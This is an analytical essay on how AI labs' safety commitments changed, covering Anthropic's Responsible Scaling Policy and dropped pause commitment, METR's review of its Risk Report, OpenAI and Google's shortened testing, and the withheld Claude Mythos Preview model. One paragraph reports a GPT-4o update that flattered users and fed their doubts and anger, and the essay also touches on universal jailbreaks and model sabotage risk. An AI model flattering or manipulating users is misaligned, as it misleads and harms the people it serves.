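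GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a British research centre, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Because the commitment covered training as well as deployment, it was much more demanding than a rule about releases alone.

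To notice in time that a model was approaching a threshold, Anthropic also committed to testing its models each time their effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to leave a sixfold margin. For example, if a danger would appear at 60 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning at 10. A model that passed at 9 units would face another test by 36, before it reached 60.

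Anthropic expected rivals to copy its policy, and it thought that by the time its models needed the highest levels of protection, governments would see the danger and help. Its promise to pause was partly a bet that others would join in before pausing became expensive.

### The changes before 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy, the latest in July 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
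|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause commitment, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible testing and a broader competitor clause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds, and no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No pause commitment, but new Risk Reports and public safety goals |
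| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research, and a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New threshold for automated AI research, and fewer staff with access to unredacted Risk Reports |

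Version 1 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, not in an ordinary commercial race. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would have to consult governments.

Version 2 contained a much broader competitor clause, which a careless company could now trigger, not just a rogue state. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. Anthropic would have to admit publicly how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025.

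At the same time, Anthropic relaxed two testing rules that it had failed to meet. After the policy's first year, it reported that it had completed one set of tests three days late, had left basic techniques out of others, and in one area had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold margin. Version 2.0 extended the testing interval from three months to six and removed the fixed margin. The company said, plausibly, that the lapses had posed minimal risk and that rushed tests were worse tests. Version 2.0 also made one requirement tougher, since Anthropic now had to argue that a model was well short of a threshold and could not simply rely on tests chosen in advance.

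The next two changes came shortly before Anthropic first had to meet the ASL-3 standard. On 31 March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before it built models at the level below. Because the policy left ASL-4 largely undefined, that promise was the main thing keeping Anthropic from reaching ASL-3 without knowing where it would have to stop next. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not develop in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

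Then, on 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 extended that exclusion to every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic argued that the relevant danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It said they were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards for all kinds of requests, than through an employee who stole the weights. This argument is reasonable, but the timing made it hard to trust. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had corrected a badly written rule or lowered the standard in order to meet it.

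The policy made Anthropic's models safer. To comply with ASL-3, the company built classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. It used these safeguards even though it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold. The successes Anthropic listed for the policy in 2026 did not include a pause. The safeguards had been ready when the company needed them, so its commitment to stop had not been tested.

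### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. In the policy itself, it blamed the collective action problem for the change. In the announcement, it explained more fully, citing three difficulties that it said had made the old policy unworkable at higher levels.

Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and its results were still unclear. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

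Governments had also shifted their priorities toward growth and competitiveness, and there had been little progress on safety in Washington. Finally, one company could not meet the highest requirements by itself. The think tank RAND has described five levels of security for model weights, the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers in a top-priority operation. RAND says that level is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

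This last difficulty would exist even without rivals, but competition makes it much worse. A lab could wait ten years for better security and then carry on if it had no competitors, but with several it would probably be out of business by then.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and helped lead the rewrite, defended it by arguing that if the company must stop when it crosses a threshold, its staff have a strong reason not to declare the threshold crossed. This is easy to do because the tests are ambiguous, and an honest person can read the same results either way.

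A company's decision to declare a threshold crossed could depend heavily on what the declaration would cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a declaration would trigger a pause costing the company $10 billion, while failing to declare a real crossing would eventually cost it $20 billion in lawsuits and lost trust. If the company cared only about money, it would declare a crossing only if it thought the probability of one was above 50%. If the declaration instead required $1 billion in extra safeguards and reports, the company would make it at any probability above 5%.

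On 10 February, two weeks before the policy was rewritten, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that a crossing was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic was therefore willing to take precautions without declaring that a threshold had been crossed, at least when they did not involve stopping.

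Karnofsky's argument is persuasive about honesty. A company will more readily admit to a danger if the admission commits it to very little, but such an admission also does less to protect anyone. Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause and let an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. That would have directly addressed the incentive to deny danger, though it would not have helped where the required safeguards were impossible to put in place.

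Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had called the commitment binding. The company's defenders had relied on it in the dispute over Claude 3. Anthropic could fairly say that it had always called the policy a living document and that its board could change it. But a company that can amend a commitment at any time has not bound itself as most people understand the word, and Anthropic's staff should not have encouraged people to think it had.

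The text of the old policy supports the critics on another point. Since 2024, the competitor clause had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a reckless rival made that necessary, so Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and used the clause if it had to. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" and was only likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains the same admission. No rival had made a move that could explain the timing, and Anthropic gave up the commitment because of what it expected rivals to do.

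One argument for acting early is that a rule rewritten during a crisis would look worse and might be written badly. The competitor clause also would not have released Anthropic from its commitment if the safeguards were impossible and all its rivals were acting responsibly. A narrower amendment could have covered that case, but Anthropic removed the whole commitment.

GovAI's verdict on the new policy was mixed, and the differences between the old and new versions do go in both directions.

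| | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic must stop training or deploying | Anthropic must publish its reasoning, and must delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Standard for safeguards | Keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable | Company plans, plus industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
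| Role of rivals | Grounds for an exception | Decide whether Anthropic has any duty to delay |
| Highest-risk models | Safeguards largely undefined | A strong argument that the risk is contained, recommended for the whole industry |
| Published risk analysis | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Under the new policy, the public learns more but has fewer promises it can rely on. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise when doing so hurt its business. If Anthropic would have broken or evaded that promise, the public has lost little.

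### The rules now in force

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is greatest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers and malicious employees could not use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the system itself has no dangerous goals. This would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic's own, more modest plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development and search them for suspicious behaviour, and test Claude's conduct systematically. Anthropic does not guarantee that these measures will make such a model safe.

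A separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets dated goals for this work. They aren't binding, but Anthropic promises to grade itself on them publicly and not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. The early results are decent. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to find at least as much as all the outside hackers in the company's reward programme combined. This goal took money and effort, but it never required Anthropic to stop anything.

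The Risk Reports have taken over most of the pause's role. In each one, Anthropic must assess the danger from its models after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to go ahead. The rules are stricter if the absolute risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to it. Anthropic must then publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors, must both approve the report.

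This procedure is better than the one in version 2's competitor clause, because more people have to put their names to the decision. But all of them belong to Anthropic or its governing bodies. Outside reviewers must examine a report if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. They can criticise the company's conclusions but can't stop a model.

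### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Appendix A of the policy contains the only remaining duties to delay, and they apply only to highly capable models.

The first duty applies if Anthropic has such a model or is about to develop one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Waiting shrinks the lead, so the duty can end before the safety work is done. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead and needs a year to make its model safe. After seven months, its lead is down to two months, and if it decides that this is no longer significant, it can go ahead with five months of safety work unfinished.

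The second duty applies when Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. If even one of them cannot, the duty does not apply. When it does apply, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are, as far as it can tell, at least as good as theirs.

Under a third commitment, if a competitor introduces a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

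These conditions don't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one lab is careless or secretive. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and when it doesn't know, neither duty applies. A rival can therefore release Anthropic from its obligation by concealing its safety work, just as it can by doing none.

Anthropic would give up little by meeting these duties, so it will probably keep its word. It promised more in the old commitment, but that promise was harder to believe. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also stated in the policy that it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, though it was already free to do so.

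### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, was the second under the new rules and their first large test. Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of all 186 pages, notes that the company raised its estimates for two of the four main dangers but put none above "low." The rating for the danger that a misaligned model might cause serious harm rose from "very low" to "low."

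The company also disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Given the publication date, the gap must have opened by September 2025, when the pause commitment was still in force. An if-then rule is of little use while the company wrongly believes its safeguards are working. Anthropic might not have published the failure under the old policy, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, gave it credit for doing so. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the document, he admits he was wrong to doubt the value of these reports and calls this one a moderately positive update, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst.

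The most contested rating was for AI that speeds up AI research. People worry about this danger because a lab that works faster soon has better models, which can speed up its work further. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" but was less confident than before, because its models now scored too high on its best tests for the results to be very informative.

By then Anthropic had redefined the relevant threshold twice. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. For the threshold to be met under version 3.4, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained without much help from AI, it must be plausible that AI research tools are largely responsible, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further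 acceleration. If capabilities would normally have grown ninefold in a year, twice the pace means roughly 81-fold growth, because the second year's growth multiplies the first.

The last revision excludes a case that the earlier wording might have covered, in which progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it steady. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, yet the threshold is not met. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration. The distinction makes sense, but Anthropic introduced it only five weeks before publishing a report in which it had to decide whether it had met the threshold.

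### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, criticised Anthropic's first Risk Report in May for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the text (METR, 2026). Anthropic later gave METR a private version of the August report and a large amount of internal data.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic treats as an early warning.

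*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which differed in tone. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

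The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a second report, in which METR itself estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Nobody could have shown conclusively in August that Anthropic had crossed the line, but the public wording gave readers too little idea of how close it was.

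This result fits poorly with Karnofsky's argument. The new policy had removed the automatic pause, and with it the main reason to avoid declaring that a threshold had been crossed, but the public version was still more reassuring than the private one. Other incentives may have remained, such as a wish to avoid alarming customers and regulators, or the staff may have believed their estimate was a little high.

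METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, so readers could not judge for themselves. The company said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is legitimate and related to safety, but it means competition weakened the outside scrutiny that was supposed to make up for the lost commitment.

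### The threshold and what followed

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. In an amended prospectus, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's publication, it said in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes both filings and points out that Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before the second amendment, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as what it has already seen.

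Karnofsky's argument is more convincing this time. Anthropic declared a threshold met based on a forecast, which it would have been much less likely to do if the declaration had obliged it to stop. But the new policy may not be the only reason for the declaration. METR had just published its doubts, and securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about known risks.

The declaration triggered no automatic pause. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and required Anthropic to stop if it reached that threshold without the matching safeguards. That rule might not have applied in November either, because it depended on a model's actual abilities and Anthropic thought its current models fell short. Under the new rules, the declaration made the first duty in Appendix A relevant, because Anthropic now seemed to expect a highly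 capable model soon. But that duty would have bound the company only if it also had clear evidence that OpenAI, Google and everyone else were well behind, which would have been very hard to get in such a close race.

Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary steps. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It had also delayed training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on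 AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that this waiting period could grow.

These steps include limits on training as well as on release. Amodei presented them as first steps towards a law he wanted for every frontier lab, not as a requirement of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the essay announcing them, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

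Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, considered the 14-day waiting period almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level of ability, so the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. The true delay could be even shorter, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Anthropic called the period a small first step and an experiment. Its value probably depends more on whether the company lengthens it when a rival is catching up than on the initial two weeks.

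More surprisingly, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the release pause, even as the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally, grew more critical of it. A single day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been responding to something else in the announcement, like the hint that Anthropic had a model too powerful to sell. But they evidently did not see a pause by one lab as the ruinous mistake Anthropic had described in February.

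## Shorter testing and looser rules at OpenAI and Google, 2024 to 2025

Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI and Google relaxed several precautions. None of these changes was as clear a reversal as the launch of Bard or the end of Anthropic's pause commitment. Both companies kept most of their safety procedures but allowed less time for them or changed their requirements.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) calls this pattern "ethics suppression". A company's review bodies stay in place but lose influence over its decisions, often because faster development leaves them less time. Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents, which can reveal a pattern but can't prove that competition caused it. The evidence that competition was the cause varies a good deal across the five changes below.

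| Date | Change | Who links it to competition |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI fits its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week | Insiders |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Google |
| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card | Critics |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reportedly gives testers of its newest models only days | Insiders |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adopts a competitor clause | OpenAI |

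### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it had published the previous December. Staff had to test the model for dangerous capabilities and report the results to a Safety Advisory Group, which advised the company's leaders.

The testers did this in one week, according to a July 2024 *Washington Post* investigation that the Sun Journal republished. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressured to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the tests began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Many employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the company treated its new framework as an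 afterthought.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the *Post* that the schedule had been "squeezed" but that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed beforehand and had evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

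The fallback was a real safeguard because the team could reject the new model without cancelling the launch. But it depended on someone recognising a problem within days, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

The contrast with GPT-4's six months is also less stark than it looks. OpenAI spent those months improving GPT-4 as well as testing it, whereas the single week covered only the framework's evaluations of GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside red teamers tried versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch, to late June, about six weeks after it. Some of the later work may have concerned unreleased features, since OpenAI had initially held back some of the model's multimedia functions for more safety work.

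The *Post*'s sources blamed the launch date and did not name a rival. That September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began on 14 May. It also reported that an analysis completed after the launch found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's system card, published in August, rated the model's persuasiveness just inside the medium band, where the framework still permitted release. If both accounts describe the same finding, with more time OpenAI would have known more about its model before the launch, but its rules would still have allowed the launch.

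OpenAI's preparedness team had concluded, "Let's not do it again." A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

### Days for the next models

Nine months later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers had previously had months, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newest model, o3, works through a problem in steps before answering. Sources said OpenAI wanted quicker releases to keep up with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the shorter schedule "reckless" and said OpenAI should have been growing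 more careful.

The *Financial Times* also questioned what the tests covered. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by fine-tuning its models, which means training them further on a subject such as virology, and then seeing how much they could help someone with bad intentions. This requires custom data and outside experts. OpenAI had reportedly done it only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model, included a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for anything newer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the paper, as quoted by Outsource Accelerator, that the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping this promise.

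Testers had also evaluated checkpoints, versions of a model saved before its development is finished. A former technical employee said it was bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are." OpenAI also said that it followed best practice and described its methods openly, and that no agreed standard required fine-tuning.

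Four days after the *Financial Times* story, OpenAI published a new version of its framework that relied more openly on automation. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argued that OpenAI could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep pace. OpenAI must run automated tests on every model the framework covers. Experts then carry out slower "deep dives," such as red teaming or laboratory studies, to check that the automated tests measure the right things. If a model scores below a preset level on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group can clear it without a deep dive.

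The new text also covers fine-tuning less than Adler had hoped. It gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do when OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights. For other models, it calls for testing a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, which shows the model's existing abilities but not what further training could add.

### Whether faster tests are worse tests

Automation can make up for a much shorter testing period. Suppose a team has a 2% chance each day of finding a particular fault. Its chance of finding the fault is about 10% after 5 days and 97% after 180. If automation makes the search 36 times faster, the team has that 97% chance after only 5 days.

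Shorter testing catches a fault only if the tests cover it. Testers of GPT-4 discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. OpenAI can now write automated tests for those capabilities and run them in an afternoon. But a more capable model may have dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and people often find these by experimenting with the model for weeks.

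Outsiders know that OpenAI's testing became shorter, but not whether it became worse. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing the results of three checks. It could run its current automated tests on the original GPT-4 to see whether they detect within days what people took two months to find. It could order deep dives on a random sample of the models that its automated tests had cleared, and report how often the experts disagreed with those tests. It could also repeat the main tests on each released model to see whether the checkpoints it tested were as similar to the final versions as it says.

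In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts and anger. The company acknowledged in May that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. It launched the update anyway because its automated tests and a trial with users had looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests measured flattery. The incident shows OpenAI trusting its test results over people who had noticed something those results did not show. It is not evidence that the framework's own tests had deteriorated, because the fault had nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

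### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) also lets the company reduce the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area without comparable safeguards. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has Critical capability if it could create a new kind of danger. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of a rival.

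It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Finally, it must keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

The last condition limits a race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 60%. This condition would let OpenAI drop to 61%, but not to 60%. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't use OpenAI's change as a reason to go lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. But a third lab that blocked only 30% could give both a reason to weaken their safeguards, so the least careful lab still has a lot of influence. The condition on overall risk ought to prevent such large drops, since a popular service that let through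 39% of dangerous requests instead of 1% would probably do more harm, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it must, under the framework, consider the risk other companies' models already pose. The clause's conditions, including the duty to tell the public, don't apply here, so OpenAI can take a careless rival into account without invoking the clause. The framework doesn't specify how much weight the group should give this risk, so it might matter very little.

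The critical blog AI Lab Watch found the new framework clearly better organised than the old one and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it objected that OpenAI had not specified how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework was not "much of a commitment." The same vagueness weakens the competitor clause, because a company that has never said how reliable a safeguard must be can accept a weaker one without formally lowering its standard.

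OpenAI loosened only some of the framework's rules. It stopped tracking persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o had reached medium, because it thought the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm. But it still had to restrain training by halting development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the competitor clause. Using it secretly would break the clause's terms, so the absence of an announcement is decent evidence that OpenAI has not used it, though not proof. OpenAI adopted the clause in case a rival behaved recklessly, and did not say that one already had.

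The clause still appears to be in force. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when it thought its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite already in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and still linked to the April 2025 announcement as its framework. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no replacement between early October and 9 November. Astra therefore reached the Critical level before OpenAI had finished the update, although OpenAI required stronger safeguards for it, not the weaker ones the clause could permit.

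### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google had sped up its internal reviews after ChatGPT came out, and in 2025 its public reporting also fell behind its releases. On 25 March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Subscribers and developers got the model first, and people with free accounts could use it within days.

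Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered this an experimental release, meant to gather feedback before the full launch. Doshi said Google had already tested the model's safety, including by red teaming, and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. This was two months ahead of the schedule Doshi had described, because Google did not declare the model generally available until June. Critics objected to the schedule because millions of people could already use the model. In July 2023, Google and six other companies had promised the White House to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on all significant new models they released to the public. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had also committed to being open about how it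 assessed and managed risk. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

The critics are right that a model anyone can use for free has been released to the public, whatever the company calls it. It is harder to say that Google broke the letter of its promises, because neither included a deadline for publishing a report. But one of the main purposes of a report is to let outsiders object before people start using the model, and they can't do that if it comes out late. OpenAI had been slower with GPT-4o, publishing the system card 87 days after launch, though it had summarised its risk ratings on launch day.

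Doshi told TechCrunch that Google was releasing models faster to keep up with a rapidly changing industry, though Google did not blame its rivals for the missing model card. Critics concluded that competition had caused the delay. That is a reasonable inference, but Google could have released the model quickly and still written the card during testing. The delay may be due as much to how little Google valued the document as to a lack of time.

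### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google had made its best-known promise of restraint in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Its new AI principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technologies likely to cause overall harm.

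On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In its revised principles, Google promises human oversight, testing, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but rules out no particular use. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals including national security.

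Google itself cited competition as a reason, which it did not do for the late model card, but it described competition between countries rather than companies. Hassabis and Manyika suggested that if American companies refused to work on defence, democratic countries might lose something more important than revenue.

The timing is also consistent with commercial rivalry. OpenAI had removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. That November, Meta allowed American defence agencies to use its models, and Anthropic began offering them Claude through the data company Palantir. In December, OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. By February 2025, Google's pledge was stricter than its main competitors' rules. In July, the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

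Critics infer from this that Google wanted the business. The contract was worth less than 0.1% of its parent company's annual revenue, so it can't have been much of a motive by itself, though it might lead to larger contracts. The awards also came five months after the change and don't show what Google's leaders were thinking in February.

Google did not argue that the dangers behind the 2018 pledge had gone away. Margaret Mitchell, who formerly co-led its ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would probably now work directly on technology that can kill people. The new principles allow this but don't require it, and there is a serious argument that democratic armies will buy AI anyway and should get it from companies that care about human rights. But the new promise is much harder to check. Building a weapon was enough to break the old pledge, whereas critics would now also have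 to show that Google's oversight was inadequate or that the project violated international principles. That is difficult because military projects are often secret.

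## Claude Mythos Preview, withheld for nine weeks in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic feared it could make cyberattacks far more frequent and destructive. Nine weeks later the company released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class with added safeguards. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, and in November it was still limiting who could use its models without those safeguards.

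### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Someone who finds such a flaw can repair it or use it to break in. Anthropic expected other AI developers to have similar models soon, so it wanted to give defenders a head start.

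Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use, or roughly $2 million per organisation, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. By June the project had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, with 1,094 of those ratings confirmed, according to Winsome Marketing, which credits The Hacker News. Nine weeks was a short head start, because after a flaw is found someone has to write a repair and users have to install it.

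OpenAI had mostly guessed at GPT-2's dangers, but independent tests supported Anthropic's warning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

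### What rivals did

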